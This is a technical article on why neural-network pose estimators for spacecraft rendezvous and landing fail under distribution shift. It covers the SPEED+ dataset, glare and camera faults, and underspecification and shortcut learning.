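# Distribution shift in learned perception for autonomous spacecraft

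## What learned perception does on a spacecraft and how it is trained

Learned perception in spaceflight uses a neural network to turn camera images into measurements that a spacecraft can steer by. It matters most when a servicing craft closes in on a satellite to inspect or refuel it, a tug approaches a piece of debris, or a lander descends to a surface. To approach a satellite, a craft needs the target's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the camera. The craft must often work this out without help from the target, since dead satellites send no signals and may tumble, and few were designed for another craft to approach.

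*Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (Francesch Huc and D'Amico, 2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing a camera: it is cheap and light, it draws little power, and satellites commonly carry one already to determine their own attitude. A single camera produces a flat image, so software has to recover the third dimension. Older systems did this by matching edges in the image to a 3D model of the target. Neural networks have since taken over much of that job, at least in research.

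### From camera frame to thruster command

Engineers divide a spacecraft's approach to its target into three functions, described in Banker, Wozniak and colleagues' (2026) paper on their MMEDR-Autonomous rendezvous framework. Navigation estimates where the target is, guidance plans a path, and control fires the thrusters to follow it. The network performs the first step of navigation.

The camera records each frame as a grid of brightness values, typically a couple of million of them. Many systems first find the target satellite and crop the frame around it, so that it fills about the same share of the image at three metres as at ten. The network then either estimates the pose directly from the crop or finds the pixel positions of known points on the satellite, from which a solver computes the pose.

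One such measurement is noisy and carries no information about speed. It therefore goes into a navigation filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the target's motion and corrects it with each new image. Candan, Oktay and Servadio (2025), in *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning for Uncooperative Target*, built a complete example in simulation around ENVISAT, a large derelict satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA). Their network finds the corners of the satellite's main body. Their filter, an unscented Kalman filter, tracks twelve numbers: three each for relative position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Between images it pushes 25 trial states, spread around the current best estimate, through the equations of orbital and rotational motion. The scatter of the results gives the uncertainty of the prediction. When an image arrives, the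 filter compares the corners the network found with the corners the prediction implies, and corrects itself:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain depends on the network's expected error relative to that of the filter's own prediction. If the network's expected error is small, the gain is large and the new image changes the estimate a lot. A badly wrong measurement is therefore dangerous when its expected error is small. When the target passes into the Earth's shadow and the camera can't see it, the filter relies on prediction alone, and its uncertainty grows.

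The guidance system uses the filter's estimate to plan a manoeuvre. *An Artificial CORTEX to Guide Satellite Rescue Missions* (Gough, 2026) describes a planner called CORTEX, which searches for a fuel-saving path that avoids keep-out zones around the target and stays within a permitted approach corridor. If the craft strays from the path, CORTEX plans a new one. If the craft seriously violates a keep-out zone, CORTEX sends it back to a passively safe orbit, where it will not drift into the target even with its thrusters off. All of this depends on the estimated distance to the keep-out zone being roughly right.

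Finally, the controller converts the plan into thruster firings, the craft moves, and the camera takes the next frame from a new place. An error in the pose can therefore change which images the network receives next. The Remora mission used such a loop in 2025. According to Impulse Space's *Starfish Space Completes Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Mission in LEO* (2025), Starfish Space's software turned images from a single visible-light camera into relative positions, computed trajectories and commanded the thrusters, repeating the cycle until one spacecraft was within about 1,250 metres of another.

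### Two ways to get a pose from an image

In a 2023 survey, Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues sort the algorithms into direct end-to-end regression and hybrid modular pipelines. The networks often have a backbone that extracts general features such as edges and corners, a neck that combines features from coarse and fine scales, and one or more heads that produce the outputs the application needs.

In direct regression, a head outputs the pose itself, for instance as three numbers for position and four for orientation (a quaternion, the standard way to write a rotation without special cases). The design is compact, but the network has to learn the target's shape and the camera's geometry from examples, without an explicit equation relating the pose to the image.

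The usual modular pipeline keeps that equation. Its network only locates keypoints, fixed points on the target such as an antenna tip, and a geometric solver does the rest. For each keypoint the camera obeys

s · (u, v, 1) = K (R X + t)

where X is the keypoint's position on the 3D model, (u, v) is the pixel where it appears, K holds the camera's calibration and s is the depth. The unknowns are the rotation R and the position t, six numbers in all. Each keypoint supplies two equations. Finding R and t from several keypoints is the Perspective-n-Point problem, PnP for short, and with more keypoints than strictly necessary the solver looks for the pose that leaves the smallest mismatch. The leftover mismatch is useful in itself. If the network has placed an antenna tip on a bright reflection, there may be no rigid pose that fits all the points well.

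Networks also differ in how they output keypoints. *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) tested one network that outputs the coordinates of eleven keypoints directly and another that produces a heatmap for each keypoint, with the brightest pixel taken as its location. The heatmap network lost less accuracy on camera images. Stanford University's SPNv2 combines the two main designs in one network, with one head that regresses the pose and another that produces keypoint heatmaps for a PnP solver. A third head separates the target from the background. According to Banker and colleagues, the extra heads guard against overfitting because features that serve several tasks are less likely to be peculiar to one.

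Both designs normally assume that engineers know the target in advance. The 3D model supplies the scale. Without that scale, a small satellite nearby and a large one far away can look the same in an image. For a target of unknown shape and size, Francesch Huc and D'Amico use a network to estimate the change in pose between successive images and a filter to track the relative orbit up to an unknown scale factor. Known manoeuvres by the observing craft can then reveal the range.

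### Training on rendered images

Training requires images labeled with the correct answers. A renderer makes these easy to produce because the engineer chooses the pose of a 3D model before the program draws it, so the label is exact. Candan and colleagues rendered 6,035 such images of ENVISAT in the graphics program Blender, with a simulated Sun casting hard shadows. They also traced a ray from the camera to each corner of the satellite to check whether another part hid it, and left hidden corners out of the training signal.

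A loss function condenses the network's error into one number. For a network that regresses the pose, the loss might combine the position error with the rotation error. Candan and colleagues, whose network draws heatmaps, used a focal loss, which pushes for a strong response at the true corner and gives less weight to the huge number of easy background pixels. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's internal weights, written θ, in the direction that lowers the loss L:

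θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimisers refine this rule. Each step uses a small batch of images, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch. Park and colleagues trained their coordinate-regressing network on 47,966 renderings in batches of 48 for 75 epochs, or about 75,000 steps.

Engineers hold back part of the rendered set from training and use it to test whether the network has learned something more general than its training images. The loss on these validation images falls quickly at first, then slowly, then levels off. Training has converged when continuing it no longer lowers this loss. The network can then handle poses it has never seen, but because the same renderer produced both sets, the validation loss measures performance only on rendered images.

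Training on labeled images from orbit would avoid the problem, but very few exist. A servicing craft usually has no pictures of its target until it arrives. Past missions photographed other spacecraft, but they produced few images of any one target, and those cover a narrow range of angles and lighting. Most of these images lack labels because the mission did not record the relative pose or the operator never published it. Researchers can label poses by hand afterwards, but this introduces errors. For Tango, a satellite from the Swedish-led PRISMA mission and probably the most studied target in this field, Park and colleagues had 25 flight images to test on.

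### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

The training distribution is the population of images that the training images came from, including how often each kind of image occurs. An image is in-distribution if it comes from that population, such as a held-out rendering of Tango made by the same program with the same range of lighting. It is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different population, such as a photograph with lens flare when no training image had any.

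Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of images used in training and the distribution met in use. It can arise even when every image met in use could have appeared in training. For example, half of the rendered images in SPEED+, a dataset that Park and colleagues published, have the Earth behind the satellite, but a spacecraft that approaches its target from above may see the Earth in nearly every frame. That difference in proportion may change the model's average error.

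An operational design domain is the designers' statement of the conditions under which the system is meant to work. *Adaptive Vision-Based Relative Navigation for Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Peluso and Lebègue, 2026) includes a typical condition, that no direct sunlight may enter the cameras' field of view. Guidance can enforce such a condition. To protect the sensor from damage, Banker and colleagues write it as a geometric constraint that keeps the approaching craft out of a cone on the far side of the target from the Sun, where a camera pointed at the target would also point towards the Sun.

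An image that follows such a rule can still be out of distribution. Even with the Sun behind the camera, sunlight can fall on crinkled foil that the renderer drew as a smooth grey panel.

### SPEED+ and the pose score

Because there are so few labelled images from orbit, researchers needed a substitute that at least came from a real camera. SPEED+ provides 9,531 photographs of a half-scale mockup of the Tango spacecraft, along with 59,960 rendered images split 80:20 between training and validation. Stanford and ESA used the dataset for a public competition. ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) describes the task as learning from labelled computer-generated images and then estimating poses in unlabelled images from actual hardware.

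Park and colleagues took the photographs in a dark room at Stanford with two robot arms, one holding the mockup and the other the camera. Twelve infrared tracking cameras and the arms' own position readings gave the true pose, accurate at close range to millimetres and a fraction of a degree. The lighting defines two sets:

| Set | Images | Light source | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 6,740 | Diffuse panels, in seven arrangements | Soft light reflected from the Earth |
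| Sunlamp | 2,791 | One arc lamp with a mirror, in three positions | Direct, harsh sunlight |

The photographs needed editing because robot arms and lab equipment showed in the background. For lightbox images, the team cut out the mockup and placed it against star fields or pictures of the Earth. Cutting out the mockup in the sunlamp images would have erased the flare and surface glow, so the team instead blurred away the equipment and left the area around the mockup unchanged. They also discarded some photographs, including sunlamp images with reflections so strong that a person could not even roughly judge the pose. The sunlamp set is therefore missing some of its worst frames, though it is still hard.

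Researchers compare networks on these sets by the pose score. With q and t for the true orientation and position, and q̃ and t̃ for the network's estimates, the score for one image is

2 arccos |⟨q̃, q⟩| + ‖t̃ − t‖ / ‖t‖

The first term is the rotation error in radians, and the second is the position error divided by the distance to the target. Lower is better. A network that is off by 5 degrees and by half a metre at a range of ten metres scores 0.087 + 0.05, or about 0.14. For the camera images, the competition counted a result as perfect if the rotation error was under 0.169 degrees and the position error under 2.173 millimetres per metre of distance, because the labels are no more accurate than that. Adding the two errors makes ranking easy but hides which one occurred, and the difference matters when a craft is about to dock. A score of 0.1 can mean a perfect position with the orientation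 wrong by almost 6 degrees, or a perfect orientation with the position wrong by a metre at a range of ten metres.

### Camera-based missions in 2025 and 2026

Several recent missions navigate by camera, but operators seldom disclose whether a neural network processes the images. Impulse Space describes Remora's software, a Starfish product called CETACEAN, only as "computer vision software". Inknowvation's *CETACEAN*, a copy of NASA's contract abstracts, mentions "training" on imagery from space, which suggests but does not confirm that the software has a learned component.

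Starfish has two other craft in the same position. The news site GeekWire reported in 2026 that Starfish's Otter Pup 2 was preparing for a camera-guided approach to the Australian satellite ElaraSat, with docking to follow. Starfish also intended to use CETACEAN on its full-size Otter servicing craft. *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) reported in November that the first Otter had suffered a glitch in orbit and was beyond recovery. Momentus planned a rendezvous demonstration with its Vigoride 7 for March 2026 or later, using optical, infrared and lidar sensors with what SatNews (2026) called "machine vision algorithms", a phrase that also leaves the question open.

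Starling, a swarm of small NASA satellites, used a different kind of optical navigation. Its FALCON experiment worked out a satellite's own orbit by reference to other objects in space. The full name, Fast Autonomous Lost-in-space Catalog-based Optical Navigation, suggests that it used catalogue matching rather than a learned pose network.

Infinite Orbits, a European servicing company, openly uses learned perception. *Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension* (Khan, 2026) describes its pipeline, in which an AI system detects the target and locates keypoints, then passes measurements to an unscented Kalman filter. As of July 2026, its demonstration in low Earth orbit had not yet taken place.

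A learned network has already steered a spacecraft in a simpler task. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) trained a network aboard a small satellite to find the Moon in thermal images, then used its output to turn the satellite towards the Moon. The satellite had no propulsion and was not approaching another object, so a bad estimate could at worst turn it the wrong way.

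## How glare, reflections and new backgrounds change what the network sees

A photograph taken in orbit can differ from a rendering because of how sunlight falls on the target, how the lens changes that light, and how the sensor records it. Some of the marks these effects leave in the image look much like parts of a satellite.

### Reflections, saturation and shadows

A matt surface scatters sunlight in all directions, so its brightness changes slowly as the satellite turns. Foil and polished metal act more like mirrors, reflecting most of the light in one direction. A camera in that direction records a highlight far brighter than anything around it. The highlight is a poor landmark because it slides across the surface as the camera or the satellite moves.

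A flat, polished panel produces only a short flash as it rotates. Near the Earth, the Sun appears about half a degree wide, and turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by up to two. If the panel rotates at 3 degrees a second, the beam can sweep past a camera in about a tenth of a second, perhaps a single frame. Crinkled foil has many small facets at different angles, so some part of it is nearly always glinting, and the pattern changes from frame to frame.

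In an 8-bit image, a pixel's maximum value is 255, so any light too bright for the scale is also recorded as 255. These saturated, or clipped, pixels form a white patch with no detail. The edge of the patch marks where the light exceeded that limit, which may be far from the edge of a real part. In the sunlamp photographs of SPEED+, Park and colleagues found that the glow from overexposed surfaces often hid the outline of the mockup, as an object in front of it would.

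Space has no air to scatter light into shaded areas, so shadows on a satellite are almost black and have sharp edges unless the Earth or another part of the satellite reflects some light into them. An antenna's shadow across a panel may form a stronger line than the panel's own edge, and a shaded corner may disappear from the image.

Valluri and Riviere (2026), in *Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection*, show how dark the images can get. They simulated a craft inspecting the Lunar Gateway space station and recorded the image brightness each time the planning software counted a point as inspected. When the planner checked only that the camera was in range with a clear view at a good angle, the mean brightness was 0.04, and 6% of observations exceeded 0.25. When the planner evaluated the camera images themselves, the mean was 0.57. The simulator supplied the exact pose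 throughout, so the experiment did not test how a pose network would perform on dark images.

### Stray light and backgrounds

*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the faults of space cameras and describes two forms of stray light. Both occur when light reflects between lens elements and reaches the sensor in the wrong place. Flares are distinct shapes, such as rings, discs and polygons, that appear along the line joining the light source to the centre of the image. Glare is a diffuse haze that lowers the contrast of the scene.

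The Sun can cause both from slightly outside the frame, so a rule that only keeps the Sun out of the frame does not prevent them. Lens hoods, internal baffles and anti-reflective coatings reduce stray light but do not eliminate it. The pattern also depends on how the lenses are arranged, so a flare rendered for one camera may not look much like the flare in another.

Against a black sky, almost every bright edge belongs to the target. When the Earth is behind the target, the image also contains clouds and coastlines, and the outline of a dark panel may vanish against dark ocean. A space station in the background is harder in one respect, because its panels and trusses have straight edges and corners like the target's. SPEED+ does not cover that case. Park and colleagues also inserted its Earth backgrounds at random, so the light on the satellite may not match the light on the Earth behind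 it.

### Faults in the camera

Radiation can permanently change how a pixel responds to light, creating a "hot pixel" that gives a signal even in darkness. This signal grows with exposure time. In a colour camera, the software that fills in missing colours from neighbouring pixels spreads the defect to the pixels around it. A fault in the readout electronics can turn a whole row or column black or white, which puts a straight false edge across the picture. Gallon and colleagues, citing experience from NASA's asteroid-sampling mission OSIRIS-REx, report that more than three broken pixels close together can make software misdetect objects on the surface.

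Dust is mainly a problem for landers. Thrusters kick it up from the ground, and static electricity holds the grains on the lens, where they cast soft dark spots. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity steered on its inertial sensors alone during take-off and landing, because the rising dust would have made its camera images useless. Ultraviolet light, atomic oxygen and tiny impacts also alter lens surfaces over the years, and one result is blur.

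Even a lens with no defects darkens the edges of the picture, an effect called vignetting. The light reaching the sensor falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the lens axis. For the 65-degree field of view that Gallon and colleagues simulated, the middle of each edge of the image receives about half as much light as the centre.

How long an effect lasts determines how much harm it does. Dust and broken pixels stay at the same place in the image while the target moves, so operators can map broken pixels and correct for them, as the OSIRIS-REx and Cassini teams tried to do through in-flight calibration. Until they do, the same disturbance can bias one measurement after another. Navigation filters usually treat errors in successive images as independent, and averaging does not remove an error that keeps recurring. A glint that lasts for one frame is easier to handle because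 it is absent from the frames before and after. But a flare may last as long as the Sun stays near the edge of the frame, and during a slow approach a shadow may lie across the same panel for minutes.

Gallon and colleagues found no existing collection of faulty space-camera images for training fault detectors, so they made one. It contains 5,000 rendered views of the comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko. The comet is the setting for Astrone KI, a German project to develop a craft that would use cameras to move around on a small body. Their program chose random lighting and camera directions, then added faults within set limits, for example 30 to 100 dust grains, 10 to 150 broken pixels or one to ten flares. Random pointing would have left the number of flares to chance, so they generated one group of images with the camera facing the Sun and another with it facing away.

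Each image comes with masks that mark the pixels each fault affects. The team isolated the flares by rendering the same scene again without them and subtracting one image from the other. A network can learn from such masks to outline a flare in a new image.

The dataset is an imperfect model of a real mission. The team included enough faults to provide plenty of examples, but did not estimate how often each kind would occur in flight. To cover many possible cameras, they pasted ready-made flare shapes onto the images, which is less realistic than simulating a specific lens. Successive images are unrelated, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether software distinguishes a passing flare from a dust grain that stays in place.

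### Why renderings lack these effects

The renderer behind SPEED+ is a rasteriser. It projects the triangles that make up the satellite's 3D model onto the image and computes their brightness from a formula, without following light through the scene. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) attributes much of the difference between the renderings and the photographs to this formula, which was chosen for speed rather than fidelity.

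A widely used formula of this type, Blinn-Phong, works as follows:

brightness = a + d · max(0, N·L) + s · max(0, N·H)ᵖ

N is the direction the surface faces, L is the direction of the Sun, and H lies halfway between the directions of the Sun and the camera. The constant a stands for general background light, d for matt reflection, and s and p for the strength and sharpness of the highlight. The formula treats each point on the surface separately, so it leaves out effects such as the shadow of an antenna or sunlight that bounces off foil onto the panel beside it. A program has to add these separately.

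Valluri and Riviere's simulation illustrates how misleading the Blinn-Phong brightness formula can be. One of their planners accepted a point only if it faced the Sun and the formula gave it a brightness between 0.20 and 0.83. In the simulator's ray-traced images, the mean brightness for this planner was 0.02, lower than for the planner with no lighting test. The test did not check whether another part of the station shadowed the point, which may explain much of the difference.

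The SPEED+ renderings roughly match the photographs in geometry but not in lighting. Dolgov notes that distances and poses follow similar distributions in both sets. The renderings also don't accurately reproduce saturation, which happens in the camera's sensor rather than on the satellite. Park and colleagues added blur and random noise to the renderings, but neither turns a bright reflection into a clipped white patch.

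Ray tracing, which follows the paths of light, handles shadows and reflections much better. It still needs accurate data on the creases in the foil, the condition of the surfaces after years in orbit and, for flare, the design of the lens. Engineers are unlikely to have all of this for an old satellite that nobody has visited.

The photographs show infrared markers and mounting holes on the mockup that the renderings lack, and editing left some of the glow in the sunlamp images with an unnatural outline. Part of the difference between the photographs and the renderings therefore comes from the laboratory and would not occur in space.

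### What the image statistics show

Dolgov compared the pixels of the three SPEED+ sets. Edge density is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. The last two columns give the total variation distance between each set's histogram and that of the renderings, one for pixel brightness and the other for local changes in brightness. A distance of 0 means the histograms are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

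| Image set | Clipped pixels | Edge density | Distance in brightness | Distance in local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, without augmentation | 0.07% | 10.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Lightbox | 0.08% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Sunlamp | 2.78% | 2.0% | 0.83 | 0.26 |

Clipping is about 40 times as common in sunlamp images as in renderings. In a frame of 512 by 320 pixels, the size Dolgov used, an average of about 4,600 pixels are clipped instead of 115. If most of the clipped pixels lie on or around the satellite, they can cover a large part of it.

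Networks also lose accuracy on lightbox images, which have hardly more clipped pixels than renderings, so saturation is unlikely to be the only cause. Park and colleagues point to the difference in surface texture between computer graphics and a physical model. The two photographed sets are also closer to each other in overall brightness, at a distance of 0.28, than either is to the renderings.

These averages cover whole frames, which are mostly dark background. That is why sunlamp images have the lowest edge density despite their harsh shadows, though blurring the laboratory equipment probably lowered it further. As Dolgov acknowledges, statistics for the satellite alone would better test what disturbs the network.

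### From unusual pixels to a wrong pose

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each position matches each filter. This produces a stack of feature maps, which later filters process. An early filter for edges responds to contrast, whatever caused it, so the edge of a clipped patch can produce as strong a response as the edge of a solar panel.

Many networks have batch normalisation layers between the filters to keep these responses in a standard range. Such a layer converts each response x into

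y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the feature map over the current batch of images. The network learns γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the layer normally replaces the batch values with fixed averages from training, so it normalizes images taken in orbit using the statistics of the training images.

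Suppose a feature map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on renderings, and glare raises the mean to 5. The normalization layer still subtracts 2, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 its output centres on 3 instead of 0. The next operation commonly sets negative values to zero. On renderings, this removes about half the values and leaves a pattern for later layers to use, but with glare nearly all the values pass through.

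The filters and the stored statistics depend on each other. Dolgov took ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs, and recomputed its normalisation statistics from SPEED+ renderings while leaving the filters unchanged. With a new output head trained on the result, the rotation error on renderings was 1.39 radians, compared with 1.03 with the original statistics. Errors on both sets of photographs also rose. The new statistics described the renderings better, but the filters had been trained with the old ones.

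In another group of networks, Dolgov trained the last stage of ResNet-50 on renderings, including its normalisation layers. On sunlamp images, these networks' range estimates rose by only 0.11 to 0.33 metres for each extra metre of true range, compared with about one metre on renderings, so distant targets came out much too close. Recomputing that stage's normalisation statistics from unlabelled sunlamp images restored some of their sensitivity to distance. The sunlamp images therefore still contained information about range that the networks had not used.

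Keypoint networks can fail more abruptly. A reflection may create a second peak in a keypoint's heatmap, and if that peak is even slightly higher than the true one, the estimate jumps to it. Even when glare hides the keypoint completely, the heatmap still has a highest value, so the network still outputs a location. With the SPEED+ camera, a 100-pixel error at a range of ten metres corresponds to about 33 centimetres on the target.

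The geometric solver then fits a pose to the bad point along with the good ones. A solver that minimises squared errors weights large errors heavily. One point that is 100 pixels off adds 10,000 to the total, while ten points that are each 2 pixels off add 40 together. If the solver could only slide the model sideways, one such error among eleven keypoints would move it by about 9 pixels, or 3 centimetres at ten metres. But it can also tilt the model and change its distance, so a false position for an antenna tip far from the body can twist the pose considerably. Some solvers first find a group of points that fit a single pose and discard the rest. That usually works for one bad point, but it is less reliable when the same glare has displaced several.

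Errors can also arise before the pose network runs, in the software that locates the satellite and crops the image around it. If the crop includes a bank of cloud, the satellite appears too small and off-centre, and if it contains only cloud, the pose network receives no image of the satellite. Spacecraft Pose Network, one of the networks Park and colleagues tested, works out position by fitting the 3D model to the box around the target, so an error in the box's size changes the estimated distance. Glow that makes the box 10% too large would make the target seem about 9% too close. Park and colleagues gave this network and another the correct boxes to simplify the comparison, so their results for these two exclude such errors.

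Dolgov's networks, which regress the pose directly, seldom predicted a flipped pose for Tango, although its roughly box-like shape makes that error plausible. A flipped pose would give a rotation error near 180 degrees, but only 3 to 5% of lightbox errors and 7 to 10% of sunlamp errors were within 0.3 radians of that angle, fewer than the 19% that random guessing would give. The errors were spread widely, so software that only checked for flipped poses would miss most of them.

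### Evidence from flight

Intuitive Machines' Athena lander came down near the lunar south pole in March 2025 and ended up on its side. According to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025), chief executive Steve Altemus blamed interference in the laser altimeter, the long shadows and dim light of the polar region, and the tuning of the crater recognition. The company had based its optical navigation on images taken from 100 kilometres above the Moon, which did not accurately represent how craters would look from lower down in polar light.

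*Getting Back Up*, a later account by company engineers Crain, Fischer and colleagues, instead traces the failed landing to laser range finders that returned noise rather than usable distances. Athena's altitude estimate was wrong by about 400 metres, and the lander hit a crater rim while still moving sideways. The engineers report that crater tracking worked from lunar orbit down to an altitude of less than 10 kilometres. Tim Crain had already praised its performance in what he called a "twilight space of shadows and grays", as quoted in Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on the Moon* (2025). Both accounts could be right if the lighting degraded the tracking closer to the ground, but the altitude error's link to the crash is better documented.

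Athena is also not a confirmed case of a neural network failing. Crain and colleagues describe a system that tracked craters against maps stored on board, which does not require a learned component. However, Altemus said the company was feeding the flight images into its machine learning algorithms to improve crater tracking, so a learned component is possible. The stored maps covered only the orbits before the planned landing, so the operators chose to land on schedule despite doubts about the range finders rather than wait and lose crater tracking.

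In September 2019, NASA's small Seeker spacecraft flew near a Cygnus cargo ship, using a neural network to locate Cygnus in the image and conventional software to trace its outline and find the direction to its centre. The developers had trained the network to recognise Cygnus under varied lighting and against different backgrounds, according to UT Austin's *Maruthi Akella and Students Develop Intelligent Vision System for NASA’s Seeker-1*. *Seeker 1.0 GNC Flight Performance* (Pedrotty, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the vision system worked well despite poor camera gain, the setting that scales the sensor's signal. The test was short and fairly easy. The system had to estimate only a direction, not a full pose, and the team permanently lost contact within three minutes of deployment. They traced the loss of control to faulty thrusters. For the next flight, they proposed using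 a better camera and removing the outline-tracing step.

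## Why a converged network can still fail on new images

A pose network can be fully trained, perform very well on thousands of images it has never seen, and still fail once the lighting changes. The usual test measures the network's loss on a different population of images from the one it must process during the mission.

### What a low validation loss establishes

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of images that the camera will take in use. Each consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y the true pose. For a network f and a loss ℓ, the expected loss is the average over a whole population:

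L_P(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs from P

L_Q(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs from Q

The validation loss, written L̂, is the average over n held-out images and serves as an estimate of L_P(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off this estimate can be. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the images are independent samples from P that played no part in training or choosing the network, then

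probability that |L̂ − L_P(f)| > ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²)

With the roughly 12,000 validation renderings in SPEED+, the estimate is within 0.012 of L_P(f) with at least 95% probability. For rotation error, which can reach π radians, this margin is about 0.04 radians. Four times as many images would halve the margin.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare such a test to a contract covering average performance on future data from P. The contract does not extend to Q. As *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out, Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across two populations, so the standard error guarantee built on it doesn't either. The loss in use has three parts:

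L_Q(f) = L̂ + [L_P(f) − L̂] + [L_Q(f) − L_P(f)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks with more validation images. The second is the effect of the shift. Neither L̂ nor its sampling error contains any information about Q, and neither does convergence, which also concerns only images from P.

### A network with two weights

A very small example shows how large the second bracket can be. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a target from two features, the target's width w and the image's brightness b:

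estimate = θ₁·w + θ₂·b

In every training image, both features equal the true distance d. (Real targets look smaller and dimmer as they recede, but the arithmetic is simpler if both features grow.) The squared error on a training image is

(θ₁d + θ₂d − d)² = d²·(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²

The slope of this error is 2d²·(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1) for both weights, so if they start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Both settle at 0.5, where the loss is zero. The loss is also zero on any number of held-out images from P.

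When the camera photographs a target at distance 2 and width and brightness are both 2, the network correctly outputs 2. If a flare raises the brightness to 6, the network outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, an error of 100%. No test on images from P could have revealed this error, because width and brightness are equal in all of those images.

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training images perfectly:

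| Weight on width | Weight on brightness | Loss on P | Estimate without flare | Estimate with flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Gradient descent never changes the difference between the two weights, so the starting point determines which row it reaches. Starting from 0.6 and 0, it ends at 0.8 and 0.2. Adding a million more training images of the same kind would not change the final weights, but adding one labelled image with the flare would, because only the weights 1 and 0 fit all the images.

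When features are noisy, the network with the lower validation loss can be the less reliable one on new images. Suppose width and brightness each equal the distance plus an independent random error of variance σ². A network that uses width alone has a mean squared error of σ², while one that averages the two features has a mean squared error of σ²/2 because the errors partly cancel. An engineer who chooses by validation loss will pick the second network, even though a flare can change the brightness and make its distance estimate wrong.

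### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks with about the same held-out loss. The noise-free example is a simple case, with two weights and only one condition on them. Real networks often have millions of weights but only tens of thousands of training images, which leaves the weights far more freedom to vary.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, where the best rule for P has to rely on a feature that fails in use, as in the noisy example. Identically trained networks should have the same defects if the cause is a structural conflict, but may behave quite differently on new images if the cause is underspecification.

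To study this mathematically, the researchers used a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training sets the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. Two such networks with different random first layers have practically the same loss on P. Yet the researchers found a small, constant change to the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error and barely affected the other's. They designed the change to harm that particular network, so the result shows that such directions of change exist, but it doesn't show that glare shifts images along one.

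They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their mean accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did slightly better on ordinary photographs were not reliably better on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best validation result would not have found the most robust one.

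A medical imaging experiment in the same paper is closer to the spacecraft problem, because the new images came from a different type of camera. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random seed, and tested them on photographs from a camera type absent from the training set. Accuracy varied more between the networks on those photographs than on the standard test. For two of the networks, the relationship between predicted risk and actual disease was almost the same on the four camera types in the training set, but clearly different on the fifth.

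Dolgov's spacecraft networks show a similar spread under harsh light. Three training runs without augmentation had average rotation errors between 0.31 and 0.33 radians on renderings, but between 1.48 and 1.62 on sunlamp images. The standard deviation across runs rose from 0.010 to 0.075 radians. One of the runs with augmentation was repeated with the same seed and settings on different hardware. Its sunlamp error changed by 0.14 radians, but its lightbox error changed by only 0.006.

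However, random choices in training account for only a small part of the failure. The three runs' errors on sunlamp images differ by 0.14 radians, but all three are more than 1.1 radians higher than on renderings. On lightbox images, the runs differ about as little as on renderings. Changing the seed produces only a few of the networks that would fit the training images, so this comparison may understate underspecification. Still, the drop in accuracy across all three runs suggests that something in the training images or the network's design leads them to learn similar rules.

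### Shortcut learning

One possible cause is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test images from the training population but fails on systematically different ones. Some rules that fit the training images also work on held-out images from the same population. These include both shortcuts and the rule the designers intended, so passing an in-distribution test doesn't show which one the network learned.

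Their demonstration used a small network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

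Such shortcuts also arise in practical systems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. It could then predict pneumonia fairly well from how common the disease was at each hospital, using little information about the patient's lungs.

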